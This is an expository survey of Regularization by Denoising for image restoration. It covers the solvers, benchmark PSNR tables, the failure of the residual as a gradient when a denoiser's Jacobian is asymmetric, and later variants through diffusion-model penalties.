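The answer (0.75, 0.25) happens to equal D(y), the result of a single pass. Romano and colleagues derived the condition under which the RED version of ADMM coincides with plug-and-play. For a fixed W, every eigenvalue must be either 1 or β/λ, where β is the weight on the squared distance. Here β is 1, so β/λ is 0.5 and the condition holds. With λ = 6, RED would return (0.625, 0.375), but D(y) would not change. Real denoisers almost never meet the condition, so RED and plug-and-play generally give different images.

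### Three solvers

Romano and colleagues gave three algorithms for minimising E. Each takes as input the measurement y, the matrix H, the noise level σ, the weight λ, a denoiser with a fixed noise setting, and a number of iterations.

Steepest descent moves a short way against the gradient:

x ← x − γ[Hᵀ(Hx − y)/σ² + λ(x − D(x))]

with the step size γ = 2/(1/σ² + λ). Each iteration runs the denoiser once. In the two-pixel example γ is ⅔, and the contrast x₁ − x₂ goes from 1 to 0.333, 0.556 and 0.481 on its way to 0.5. For a real blur the method is slow, because each run of the denoiser brings only a small correction towards the measurement.

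The ADMM solver also needs a penalty parameter β. It keeps the x-update and u-update of plug-and-play, but its v-update has an actual penalty to minimise. Setting the gradient to zero gives λ(v − D(v)) + β(v − x − u) = 0, which leads to the repeated update

v ← [λD(v) + β(x + u)] / (λ + β)

At this point, plug-and-play would compute D(x + u), whereas RED denoises the previous v and averages the result with x + u. Solving the v-update accurately would take several runs of D per iteration, but Romano and colleagues found that one was enough, so RED needs about as much computation as plug-and-play.

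The fixed-point solver sets the gradient of E to zero, but puts the old image inside D and the new one everywhere else. This leaves a linear system for the new image:

(HᵀH/σ² + λI) x_new = Hᵀy/σ² + λD(x_old)

Each iteration denoises once and then solves the system. In the two-pixel example, the update is x ← (y + 2D(x))/3. Starting from (1, 0), the denoiser returns (0.75, 0.25) and the update gives (0.833, 0.167). The next two iterations give (0.778, 0.222) and (0.759, 0.241), and each iteration cuts the remaining error to a third. When noise is the only damage, every iteration takes a weighted average of the measurement and a denoised image. Milanfar and Delbracio compare this structure to the repeated denoising in diffusion models.

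In the experiments, steepest descent ran for 1,500 iterations, while ADMM and the fixed-point solver ran for 200. ADMM converged in the fewest iterations when it ran the denoiser three times per iteration. When ADMM ran the denoiser once per iteration, the fixed-point solver was faster.

Convergence is harder to establish without the convexity argument. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* describes a proximal-gradient version of RED that reaches a fixed point if D is non-expansive. Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *A note on the convergence of RED algorithms under minimal hypotheses*, treat the denoiser as an approximate projection onto a set of plausible images and ask when the iterations approach the true image. They rewrite a steepest-descent iteration as a step part of the way from x to D(x), followed by a correction towards the measurement. They could prove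 convergence only for a variant that computes the correction at the partly denoised image instead of at x. It is still not known whether the original iteration converges under comparable assumptions.

Traonmilin and Aujol's convergence rate is best when each step moves all the way to D(x), which turns the variant into a form of plug-and-play. They therefore ask what theoretical setting would justify using RED. Their analysis gives only an upper bound on the error, so it does not show that RED restores images worse than plug-and-play, but it also shows no advantage for RED.

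### Deblurring and super-resolution experiments

Romano and colleagues tested RED with two very different denoisers, a median filter and TNRD. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it, a crude method with no particular connection to Gaussian noise. TNRD was one of the best denoisers of the time, and they used a published model trained only to remove Gaussian noise of level 5.

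For deblurring, they blurred ten standard test images with either a uniform 9 × 9 average or a Gaussian of width 1.6 pixels, and added noise of level √2. For super-resolution, they blurred nine images with the same Gaussian, kept every third pixel in each direction and added noise. The description gives this noise level as 5, but the heading of the results gives √2. The main competing methods were NCSR, which represents patches by a few building blocks and uses similar patches elsewhere in the image, and plug-and-play with the same TNRD model. IDD-BM3D is a version of BM3D adapted to deblurring, and ASDS-Reg is another patch-based method. The table gives the average PSNR in dB.

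| Method | Uniform blur | Gaussian blur | Super-resolution, 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | – | – | 25.13 |
| Total variation | 28.21 | 29.22 | – |
| ASDS-Reg | 29.84 | 30.11 | 28.16 |
| IDD-BM3D | 30.06 | 30.92 | – |
| NCSR | 30.36 | 31.09 | 28.48 |
| Plug-and-play, TNRD | 30.38 | 31.33 | 28.63 |
| RED, median filter, steepest descent | 27.18 | 29.09 | 27.32 |
| RED, TNRD, steepest descent | 30.31 | 31.08 | 28.65 |
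| RED, TNRD, ADMM | 30.40 | 31.16 | 28.61 |
| RED, TNRD, fixed point | 30.40 | 31.17 | 28.62 |

The median filter did surprisingly well, beating bicubic interpolation by 2.19 dB and nearly matching total variation on the Gaussian blur. Four of the uniformly blurred images also appear in the DeepRED experiments, where Mataev and colleagues report that their PSNR averaged 20.94 dB before restoration. RED with the median filter raised that average to 27.02 dB. Much of the gain must come from the data term, which contains the exact blur, and the penalty mainly has to keep the inversion from amplifying noise.

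With TNRD as its denoiser, RED matched or slightly beat NCSR on average, although nobody had trained TNRD for either task. The penalty seems to inherit its denoiser's weaknesses. On the uniformly blurred "Barbara", a photograph full of repeating stripes, NCSR reached 28.10 dB and RED's fixed-point solver reached 27.27 dB, probably because TNRD does not compare distant patches. On "Butterfly", RED reached 30.41 dB and NCSR reached 29.68 dB.

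RED and plug-and-play were nearly tied, with plug-and-play ahead by 0.16 dB on the Gaussian blur. Romano and colleagues therefore claim equal quality and argue for RED as easier to tune. Plug-and-play did not converge with TNRD, so they stopped it after 200 iterations, the number that gave the best average PSNR. Its quality tended to fall after that, and its results changed erratically with the starting value and growth rate of β. In the ADMM version of RED, changing β affected the speed but not the final PSNR. This is good evidence that RED is more stable, at least with this denoiser. The PSNR figures overstate the quality of both methods because the researchers tuned the parameters on the test images.

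Plug-and-play and RED were tuned differently, as the denoiser's noise level shows. For the uniform blur, plug-and-play started at a level of about 22.6 and lowered it to about 3.1 over 200 iterations, while RED stayed at 3.25 throughout. Romano and colleagues chose a small fixed value because varying it would change the penalty, and because even a weak denoiser should leave the final image unchanged. The value still affects image quality, and they had no automatic way to choose it.

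The way they adjusted this setting is in tension with the theory's assumption of homogeneity. To make the level-5 model act at level s, they multiplied the image by 5/s, denoised it and divided the result by the same number. This scaling would have no effect if the denoiser were exactly homogeneous. If homogeneity held for small changes in brightness at every image, it would also hold for large ones, because a large change is a series of small ones. The PSNR varied with s, so TNRD can only be approximately homogeneous.

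The λ used for deblurring is also much too small for removing noise or an adversarial perturbation from an otherwise undamaged image. When the data term includes the noise variance σ², the shrink factor becomes 1/(1 + λσ²(1 − μ)). The uniform blur settings were λ = 0.02 and σ² = 2. With those values and H equal to the identity, a pattern that a linear denoiser removes completely would keep 96% of its strength. Such a small λ works for deblurring because blur weakens the data term's effect on fine patterns, so the penalty can outweigh it there.

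### Combining RED with other methods

DeepRED, by Mataev and colleagues, adds the RED penalty to the Deep Image Prior, a method that needs no training images. The Deep Image Prior takes an untrained network with a fixed random input and adjusts its weights to make its output, after passing through H, match the damaged measurement. Such networks tend to reproduce natural structure before noise, so the fitting gives a restored image if it stops before the noise returns. DeepRED applies the RED penalty to the network's output and uses ADMM to keep the denoiser separate from the network, so fitting the weights does not require differentiating D.

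On nine colour images damaged only by noise of level 25, non-local means alone reached 29.13 dB and RED with non-local means reached 29.3 dB, a gain of less than 0.2 dB. The Deep Image Prior reached 30.53 dB, and DeepRED, which combines it with RED, reached 31.24 dB, a gain of 0.71 dB. In four-fold super-resolution of five test images, DeepRED averaged 30.72 dB, compared with 30.23 dB for RED with BM3D and 29.95 dB for the Deep Image Prior. Adding the RED penalty also made the result less sensitive to the stopping time. DeepRED was slower, taking 9.5 minutes per image at 1,800 iterations, compared with 6.6 minutes for the Deep Image Prior.

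In *Net2Net*, Yuan, Wang and Meng (2025) use the same combination to remove real camera noise, with the pre-trained network DRUNet as the denoiser. They derive exact homogeneity from the fact that DRUNet adds no constants in any layer and uses only activations that preserve scaling. However, DRUNet also takes a map of the noise level as input, so the proof strictly applies only if the map is scaled along with the image. They also measured the asymmetry of the Jacobian, ‖J − Jᵀ‖² / ‖J‖², which was 0.0004 for DRUNet, 0.0259 for TNRD and over 0.7 for both BM3D and non-local means.

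On PolyU, a set of real photographs from 40 scenes, Net2Net reached 38.82 dB, compared with 37.17 for the Deep Image Prior and 38.74 for the best rival. The comparison does not include DRUNet on its own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from RED. Yuan and colleagues also claim guaranteed convergence to a global optimum, but this does not follow from their conditions. They do not check passivity, and fitting a network's weights is not a convex problem even if the penalty is convex. Mataev and colleagues had declined to guarantee that DeepRED converges because of this non-convexity. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (2025) extends RED beyond photographs to values attached to the nodes of a graph.

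## What the algorithm solves when no penalty matches the denoiser

All three RED solvers use the denoising residual x − D(x) as the gradient of the penalty. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, noticed that with many practical denoisers the solvers do not minimise the RED objective E(x). They traced the problem to the step that replaces Jᵀx with Jx. Without that step, the product rule gives

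∇ρ(x) = x − ½D(x) − ½Jᵀx

for every differentiable denoiser. If D is locally homogeneous, this equals x − D(x) only when the Jacobian J is symmetric.

### A filter with no penalty

An averaging filter on two pixels is enough to show the problem. Take D(x) = Wx with

W = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

Each row adds up to 1, but the second pixel borrows more from the first than the first borrows from the second. At x = (1, 1) the filter changes nothing, so the residual is zero. The transpose gives Wᵀx = (1.2, 0.8), and the true gradient of ½xᵀ(x − Wx) is

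(1, 1) − ½(1, 1) − ½(1.2, 0.8) = (−0.1, 0.1)

The penalty factors as 0.1(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂), which is negative when x₁ lies between x₂ and 2x₂. Minimising it therefore favours some contrast that the filter would remove. With the measurement y = (1, 1), the data term ½‖x − y‖² and λ = 2, the minimiser of E is about (1.11, 0.93). The RED solvers are designed to find the point where the data gradient and the weighted residual cancel. That point is (1, 1), which is a better answer than the minimiser of the objective meant to justify the algorithm.

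Choosing a different penalty does not help. If some ρ had the gradient x − Wx, adding up that gradient along any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give the same change in ρ. Changing the first pixel and then the second gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, but the opposite order gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so no such ρ exists. Reehorst and Schniter proved more generally that if J is not symmetric, no penalty has x − D(x) as its gradient. RED then follows what *Image Modeling* calls a non-conservative vector field, which has no energy landscape to descend.

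### Tests on six denoisers

Reehorst and Schniter measured J numerically on 16 × 16 patches from 17 standard test images, changing one pixel at a time by 0.001. They tested six denoisers, each set for a noise level of 25. The table gives average squared errors, each relative to the squared size of the quantity measured. Asymmetry is ‖J − Jᵀ‖² / ‖J‖², which would equal 2 if J and its transpose were uncorrelated. The homogeneity column compares Jx with D(x), and the last column compares x − D(x) with the numerical gradient of the RED penalty.

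| Denoiser | Asymmetry of J | Homogeneity error | Error of x − D(x) as the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0205 | 0.381 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 1.50 | below 10⁻²² | 0.904 |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.0141 | 0.829 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 38,000 | 0.790 |
| TNRD | 0.0378 | 0.0218 | 0.416 |
| DnCNN | 0.0172 | 0.0179 | 1.76 |

Guessing zero would give an error of 1, so for DnCNN the residual is a worse estimate of the gradient than zero is. The full formula, which includes Jᵀx, matched the numerical gradient almost perfectly for all six denoisers.

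Both asymmetry and imperfect homogeneity cause errors. Wavelet thresholding has a perfectly symmetric Jacobian, but its error is still 0.381 because it is not homogeneous enough. Reehorst and Schniter also tried a gradient formula that assumes homogeneity but not symmetry. It cut the error for non-local means to 0.0446, but the error was still 0.356 for TNRD and 1.69 for DnCNN. For these two networks, imperfect homogeneity alone accounts for errors nearly as large as those in the table.

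This seems to contradict the brightening test of Romano and colleagues, in which all their denoisers looked homogeneous. Reehorst and Schniter ran a similar test and also found tiny errors, around 10⁻⁸ for most of the denoisers, but they changed the brightness by only a thousandth. The derivation of the gradient divides the discrepancy by that change, which multiplies the squared error by a million. A squared error of 2% means an error of about 14% of the length of D(x), which is serious when the penalty's gradient is itself a small difference between large vectors.

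They also ran steepest descent with the median filter on a photograph damaged only by noise. The data gradient and the weighted residual came to cancel each other, as they should, but E did not fall. An algorithm that adjusts its step size based on E would therefore be using misleading information.

### Tweedie's formula

None of this explains why RED restores images well. Reehorst and Schniter looked for an explanation in the ideal mean-square denoiser, which returns the average of the possible clean images. Let u be a clean image with probability density p(u), and let x = u + n, where n is Gaussian noise of variance s². The density of noisy images is

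p_s(x) = ∫ p(u) G(x − u) du

where G is the bell-shaped density of the noise. Thus p_s is a blurred version of p. Differentiating a Gaussian brings down a factor, ∇G(x − u) = G(x − u)(u − x)/s², so

∇log p_s(x) = ∇p_s(x) / p_s(x) = (1/s²) ∫ (u − x) [p(u) G(x − u) / p_s(x)] du

By Bayes' rule, the square bracket is the probability density of u given x. The integral is therefore the average clean image minus x, and the average clean image is D(x). Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

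D(x) = x + s² ∇log p_s(x)

Papers usually write σ instead of s, so the formula becomes D(x) = x + σ² ∇log p_σ(x). Here σ refers to the noise that the denoiser removes, not the noise in the measurement. The vector ∇log p_s(x), called the score, points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. The ideal denoiser moves x in that direction by s² times the score's length. For a single pixel whose clean value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, the score is −x/(v + s²), and the denoiser shrinks x toward 0, giving D(x) = xv/(v + s²).

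The ideal denoiser's residual is −s² ∇log p_s(x), which is the gradient of the penalty −s² log p_s(x). A penalty therefore exists and the Jacobian J is symmetric, whether or not the denoiser is homogeneous. For images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, for example, the ideal denoiser never returns a value above 1 however much the input is brightened, so it is not homogeneous, yet Tweedie's formula still holds. Exact MAP denoisers also have symmetric Jacobians, so a practical denoiser with an asymmetric Jacobian is neither the mean-square optimum nor a MAP estimator for any prior.

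With the ideal denoiser, RED minimises

‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² − λs² log p_s(x)

Setting λ = 1/s² makes this the MAP objective with p_s as the prior, which gives a principled value for a parameter that Romano and colleagues had tuned by hand. For the uniform blur, they used λ = 0.02 and s = 3.25. These settings make λs² about 0.21, so the prior had roughly a fifth of the weight it has in the MAP objective.

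### Score matching by denoising

Nobody can compute the ideal denoiser for natural images. One could build p_s from a collection of training photographs by placing a Gaussian bump on each, and the ideal denoiser would then be a weighted average of the whole collection. This is far too slow for a collection large enough to be useful. Training a network D_θ on noisy copies of the photographs gives a cheaper approximation. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

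E‖D_θ(x) − u‖² = E‖D_θ(x) − D(x)‖² + E‖D(x) − u‖²

where D is the ideal denoiser. The second part does not depend on θ, so training reduces the first. By Tweedie's formula, the first part is s⁴ times the squared difference between (D_θ(x) − x)/s² and the score. Training a denoiser therefore also fits its rescaled residual to the score, a connection that Vincent had made for another kind of network. Reehorst and Schniter call their account of RED score matching by denoising. On this account, x − D(x) is useful because it approximates the gradient of a real log-density, even if it is not exactly the gradient of anything.

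This explanation is better than the original, and *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* now presents RED in the same way. But it holds on average. Training makes the score accurate for natural images with Gaussian noise of level s, while RED applies the denoiser to half-restored images, whose errors may be quite different from that noise.

The images that RED algorithms seek satisfy

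Hᵀ(Hx − y)/σ² + λ(x − D(x)) = 0

At such an equilibrium, the pull towards the measurement cancels the pull towards the denoised image. If noise is the only damage and λ = 1/σ², the equation becomes x = (y + D(x))/2, so the restored image x is halfway between the measurement y and D(x), the denoised version of x. Plug-and-play with the matching setting instead returns D(y), the denoised measurement.

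Without an objective, convergence needs a separate proof. Reehorst and Schniter proved it for a proximal-gradient version of RED, which averages x with D(x) and then solves a small problem that pulls the result towards the measurement. This method converges if the data term is convex, D is non-expansive and an equilibrium exists. The fixed-point solver of Romano and colleagues is the limiting case in which D(x) gets all the weight, which the theorem excludes. An accelerated version of the proximal-gradient method reached 30 dB in 15 iterations when deblurring a photograph of a starfish, while the original fixed-point and ADMM solvers took about 50. However, its images kept changing, apparently in a small cycle around the solution.

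Their experiment with wavelet thresholding shows that convergence does not guarantee the best image. That denoiser meets the theorem's conditions and all the algorithms converged, but the final images were more than 1 dB worse than those from around the twentieth iteration.

### Restricting the search to images the denoiser leaves alone

Two of RED's inventors responded by changing the problem. Cohen, Elad and Milanfar (2020), in *Regularization by Denoising via Fixed-Point Projection (RED-PRO)*, drop the penalty and solve

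minimise ℓ(x) subject to x = D(x)

The restored image must be one that the denoiser leaves unchanged, and among those images it should agree best with the measurement. They assume that D is demicontractive, which means that for some d below 1,

‖D(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² + d‖D(x) − x‖²

for every image x and every image z that D leaves unchanged. This is weaker than non-expansiveness, because it compares x only with fixed points and even lets D move x slightly further from them. It requires neither a symmetric Jacobian nor homogeneity. The fixed points of such a denoiser form a convex set, so with a convex data term the whole problem is convex.

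Each iteration of the algorithm takes a gradient-descent step on the data term to reach v, then moves to (1 − α)v + αD(v), which requires running the denoiser once. The algorithm converges to a global solution if α is below (1 − d)/2 and the step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough. With α = 1 and a constant step size, it becomes the proximal-gradient version of plug-and-play, so that method also solves an optimisation problem under somewhat stricter conditions.

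Cohen and colleagues concede that demicontractivity is hard to verify. The constraint can also be too strict. The symmetric two-pixel filter in the earlier example leaves only flat images unchanged, so for y = (1, 0) RED-PRO returns (0.5, 0.5), which has no contrast, where RED returned (0.75, 0.25). Because the set of unchanged images must be convex, a denoiser that preserves two photographs must also preserve their average, which is a double exposure. A demicontractive denoiser that preserves real photographs must therefore also preserve many unnatural images.

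They also propose loosening the constraint by penalizing the squared distance from x to the set of fixed points. Computing that distance takes extra runs of the denoiser, three per iteration in their experiments. The table gives the average PSNR in dB for the uniform blur.

| Method | Non-local means | TNRD |
|---|---|---|
| RED, fixed point | 26.84 | 30.67 |
| RED, steepest descent | 28.34 | 30.56 |
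| RED-PRO, strict constraint | 29.40 | 29.54 |
| RED-PRO, distance penalty, steepest descent | 28.40 | 30.63 |

The strict constraint gained over 1 dB with non-local means and lost over 1 dB with TNRD. The relaxed version made little difference, though a variant that allows a small distance from the fixed points reached 30.92 dB with TNRD. Cohen and colleagues kept the original RED settings and tuned the additional RED-PRO parameters for PSNR, which favours their method. The solvers in the two RED rows are meant to reach the same equilibrium, so the 1.5 dB gap between them with non-local means suggests that at least one did not reach it, or that there was more than one equilibrium.

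### Monotone RED

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonically Convergent Regularization by Denoising*, kept the equilibrium equation and made it into an objective. Let G(x) be its left-hand side. Their monotone RED minimises

φ(x) = ½‖G(x)‖²

which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The algorithm first tries an ordinary RED step. If φ does not fall enough, it takes a gradient step on φ instead and shortens the step until φ does fall. This works for expansive denoisers and non-convex data terms, provided that φ is smooth.

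They tested it with a U-Net, a common type of image network, trained with no limit on how far it could stretch its input. On six images, ordinary RED diverged in both deblurring and compressive sensing at a 10% sampling rate, although its step size would have been safe for a non-expansive denoiser. Simply shortening the step whenever ‖G(x)‖ rose stopped the divergence in deblurring, but progress then stalled. Monotone RED came closest to an equilibrium at all three weights on the prior.

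The gradient of φ contains the transposed Jacobian of the residual, so computing it requires differentiating through the denoiser, which RED was designed to avoid. The algorithm does this only when the ordinary step fails. Even if φ falls steadily, the descent can stop where the gradient of φ is zero but G(x) is not, because φ is generally not convex. A low φ also does not mean that the image is plausible, since φ measures only the imbalance between the two pulls.

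### Denoisers built as gradients

Another solution is to choose the penalty first and derive the denoiser from it. If g is a network that turns an image into a single number, then

D(x) = x − ∇g(x)

has a symmetric Jacobian by construction, because its Jacobian is the identity minus the second derivatives of g. Training adjusts g until D removes Gaussian noise well. The residual is then exactly ∇g(x), and anyone can compute the objective ℓ(x) + λg(x) during a run.

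Cohen, Blau and colleagues, in *It Has Potential* (2021), trained three such networks: one unrestricted, one convex in its input, and one the difference of two convex networks. They restored images by steepest descent, shortening any step that did not lower the objective enough. For smooth g and ℓ and an objective bounded below, they proved that the gradient goes to zero. If g and ℓ are also convex, the algorithm reaches a global minimum. The method does not require controlling the network's Lipschitz constant, because the step size adapts to it.

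In Gaussian deblurring of 11 images, the unrestricted network reached 29.42 dB and the convex one 28.91 dB. RED reached 28.69 dB and plug-and-play 28.81 dB, both using a seven-layer DnCNN. The researchers had tuned all the methods on those images. On 500 other photographs, the unrestricted network's lead over plug-and-play shrank from 0.61 to 0.12 dB, and plug-and-play scored slightly higher on structural similarity, another measure of image quality. The gain in stability is clearer, because plug-and-play eventually diverged in all their tests.

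Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play*, found that a network with a single output number denoised poorly. They used an ordinary denoising network N, a version of DRUNet, and defined

g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖²

This is the penalty that Romano and colleagues had considered and set aside because its gradient contains a Jacobian. Hurault and colleagues accept the Jacobian and make it part of the denoiser:

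D(x) = N(x) + J_Nᵀ(x − N(x))

They train this whole expression to remove noise, and report that it performs about as well as the best unrestricted networks. Restoration alternates a gradient step on g with a proximal step on the data term. If the data term is convex and the step is small enough, the objective never increases, and every limit point of the iterates is stationary. The theorem does not require strong convexity, so it covers deblurring, super-resolution and filling in missing pixels.

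Exact gradients also have drawbacks. A user can no longer plug in any available denoiser, and training this one took about a week on a single graphics processor. Each evaluation requires both a forward and a backward pass through N. The penalty is usually not convex, so the result can depend on the starting image.

*From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues, 2025) reviews a result that the same denoiser D is also the proximal operator of a second penalty φ_D if ∇g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. A gradient-step algorithm and a proximal plug-and-play algorithm can therefore use one denoiser and minimise two different objectives. Training enforces the Lipschitz bound only through a penalty in the loss, so the proximal guarantee may fail for some images.

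### RED theory in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has relaxed some of RED's conditions, but symmetry has proved hard to avoid. *Convergent Primal-Dual Plug-and-Play Image Restoration* (2025) describes an extension, derived in the RED-PRO paper, to denoisers that are not differentiable. The extension replaces differentiability, symmetry and homogeneity with cyclic monotonicity, a condition on sums of the residual around closed loops of images, which makes the residual a subgradient (a generalised gradient) of a convex function. This helps with denoisers that have kinks, such as soft thresholding of wavelets. But cyclic monotonicity still requires a differentiable denoiser to have a symmetric Jacobian, so DnCNN does not qualify.

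*On the convergence of an adaptive denoiser driven iterative regularization* (2026) weakens the denoiser as the image approaches the solution, using the mixture hD(x) + (1 − h)x with h between 0 and 1. It also stops the iterations early. Its analysis still assumes a symmetric Jacobian and refers readers to score matching or the generalised penalty if that assumption fails.

Traonmilin and Aujol need no penalty, because their theorem for the modified RED iteration bounds the distance to the true image. Let t be the fraction of the way that each step moves towards D(x), and γ the step size on the data term. The distance shrinks by at least the factor

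r = κb + (1 − t)‖I − γHᵀH‖

per iteration, up to a remainder caused by measurement noise and by the denoiser's imperfection as a projection. Here κ measures how much γHᵀH distorts the differences between plausible images, and b limits how far the projection can land from the true image relative to where it started. The theorem requires r to be below 1. If H discards pixels, the norm is at least 1, so κb must be smaller than t.

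This guarantee is uninformative about removing an adversarial perturbation. In that case H is the identity, and with an exact projection b is at least 1, so the remainder, γ‖e‖/(1 − r), can never be smaller than ‖e‖, the length of the perturbation. Returning the attacked image unchanged would satisfy the same bound. The theorem concerns the recovery of information that H has destroyed and does not establish whether RED can remove an added perturbation.

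### Fixed points, stationary points and MAP estimates

With an ordinary pretrained denoiser, a user can claim to have found an approximate equilibrium if ‖G(x)‖ is close to zero at the end of the run. This is easy to check and requires no theory. Guaranteeing convergence before the run requires further assumptions. For the proximal-gradient version, these include a convex data term, a non-expansive denoiser and the existence of an equilibrium. It is wrong to call the result a minimiser of the RED penalty unless D is symmetric and homogeneous to a much higher accuracy than the early tests required.

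An algorithm can reach a stationary point only if there is an objective, which requires a denoiser that is built as an exact gradient or whose symmetry follows from its formula. The algorithm also needs a suitable step size. If the penalty and data term are both convex, the stationary point is a global minimum. RED-PRO finds a global minimum of a different problem, assuming the denoiser is demicontractive.

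Any global minimiser of ℓ(x) + λg(x) is formally a MAP estimate under a prior proportional to exp(−λg(x)), if that expression has a finite integral. Calling it the most probable natural image requires more. The denoiser must be the ideal one for natural images and λ must equal 1/s², and even then the prior is the blurred density p_s. The data term must also match the true probability of the damage. The usual Gaussian term does not do this for an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker chose δ based on the classifier.

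## Diffusion models as the denoiser

Romano and colleagues ran RED with one denoiser at one fixed noise level. A diffusion model is a single network trained to denoise at every level, from faint grain to almost pure noise. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but they can also serve as the denoiser D in a restoration objective.

### One network for every noise level

Each training step takes a clean image x, a random time t and Gaussian noise ε with variance 1 in every pixel, and combines them into a noised image:

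x_t = a_t x + s_t ε, with a_t² + s_t² = 1

At t = 0 the image is clean. As t grows, a_t falls towards 0 and s_t rises towards 1. *A Variational Perspective on Solving Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Mardani, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a schedule of 1,000 steps that ends with a_t at about 0.006, so less than one per cent of the image's contrast remains. The network takes x_t and t and predicts the noise, ε̂(x_t, t). Training minimises the average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖².

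A network that predicts the noise is also a denoiser, because subtracting the prediction and undoing the scaling gives an estimate of the clean image:

D_t(x_t) = (x_t − s_t ε̂(x_t, t)) / a_t

By Tweedie's formula, −ε̂/s_t also estimates the score of images noised to level t, so one network provides a score for each noise level. At low noise, only fine texture is uncertain, and the score corrects small details. At high noise, little more than the layout remains visible, so D_t returns a blurry average of many possible images, and the score points towards a plausible overall arrangement.

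### Sampling and optimising

Sampling starts from pure noise and gradually removes it to generate an image. Milanfar and Delbracio describe a version that does not rescale the image, in which a step that lowers the noise variance by 2% moves the image 1% of the way towards its denoised version. The early steps determine the layout and the later ones add detail.

To restore a damaged image, a sampler must also use the measurement y. Bayes' rule gives the score it needs:

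∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t)

The network provides ∇log p(x_t). The other term is hard to compute because y depends on the clean image, while the sampler has only the noised x_t. Computing it exactly would require averaging over every clean image that could have produced x_t. Two well-known samplers, DPS (diffusion posterior sampling) and ΠGDM, use a simple approximation that Mardani and colleagues consider crude at many noise levels. Both differentiate through the network at every step, which takes extra time and memory.

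Optimising avoids this difficulty by keeping a candidate for the clean image, x, throughout. The data term compares x with y directly, as in RED. The method adds noise only to a temporary copy of x, and the network's error on that copy measures how unnatural x is. Sampling can return many different restorations of the same measurement, while optimising searches for a single highly probable one.

### Penalising the error in the predicted noise

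Graikos, Jojic and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors*, derived such a penalty from the training loss. (They use "plug-and-play" to mean combining a ready-made generative model with a new constraint, not replacing a proximal operator.) They look for the distribution closest to the posterior, but allow it to contain only one image, x. The probability of x under a diffusion model has no usable formula, because it involves an integral over every path from pure noise to x. Diffusion training gets around this with a bound that consists of squared errors in the predicted noise, and the same bound works for a fixed network and an adjustable image. With equal weights on all noise levels, the objective is

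Σ_t E‖ε̂(x_t, t) − ε‖² − log c(x, y)

where E averages over random draws of ε. The constraint c can be any differentiable measure of how well x fits y. For a measurement with Gaussian noise, −log c is the usual data term. If x looks natural, the network separates it from the added noise fairly well. If x contains unnatural detail, the network tends to treat that detail as noise too, so its prediction misses ε.

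The algorithm starts from a random x. At each iteration it draws fresh noise, forms x_t and takes a gradient step on the objective at that t, which requires differentiating through the network. Graikos and colleagues found it hard to reach a good image when they optimised all noise levels at once, so they started at high noise levels and moved to low ones.

One of their experiments combined a diffusion model of faces with a separate classifier, whose probability for attributes such as blond hair and a smile served as the constraint. They point out that without the denoising penalty, the optimisation would produce adversarial noise that fools the classifier. With the penalty, it produced realistic faces with the requested attributes, but the images still contained visible noise from the classifier term, which the researchers removed with a final round of denoising. The penalty reduced the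 adversarial signal but did not eliminate it, at least at the weights they used.

### RED-diff

Mardani and colleagues derived a similar penalty in a different way and called their method RED-diff. They approximate the posterior with a narrow Gaussian q centred on x, and choose x to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. This divergence splits into the expected data term and the KL divergence between q and the prior.

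The divergence from the prior can be computed from scores. Adding noise to both distributions makes them more alike, until at t = T they are practically the same. The rate at which the divergence shrinks depends on the squared difference between their scores, so adding up these differences over all noise levels recovers the original divergence. As the width of q goes to zero, its score at x_t becomes −ε/s_t, while the network's estimate of the prior's score is −ε̂/s_t. The objective becomes

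‖Hx − y‖² + E[w_t ‖ε̂(x_t, t) − ε‖²]

where E now also averages over t, and w_t weights the noise levels.

Differentiating the squared error directly would again involve the network's Jacobian. Mardani and colleagues avoid this with integration by parts, which turns the weighted sum of squared score differences into a weighted sum of the KL divergences themselves, one for each noise level. Moving x shifts the noised distribution without changing its shape, so the gradient of each divergence requires the prior's score but not the derivative of that score. If the original weighting is zero at t = 0, the gradient of the penalty is

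E[λ_t (ε̂(x_t, t) − ε)]

with new weights λ_t. Each iteration estimates this average from one noise level and one draw of ε, using a single forward run of the network. Since ε averages to zero, subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, but it can make individual estimates less noisy.

The derivation treats ε̂ as the exact score of a real distribution. A trained network only approximates that score, so the RED-diff update may not be the gradient of any penalty, for the same reason as in RED.

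### Weights and the order of noise levels

The definition of D_t gives a simple relation between the error in the noise and the error in the image:

x − D_t(x_t) = (s_t/a_t)(ε̂(x_t, t) − ε)

Mardani and colleagues set λ_t = λs_t/a_t, which makes the gradient equal to λE[x − D_t(x_t)]. This is the RED gradient λ(x − D(x)), except that RED-diff adds noise before denoising and averages over noise levels. The weight on the noise error is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio a_t/s_t. It is about 0.1λ when s_t is 0.1 and about 10λ when a_t is 0.1. With equal weights, the lowest noise levels would dominate, because the error in the predicted noise grows sharply as t approaches zero. In inpainting tests, this weighting gave the best PSNR among the functions they tried, while its square root gave the best perceptual quality.

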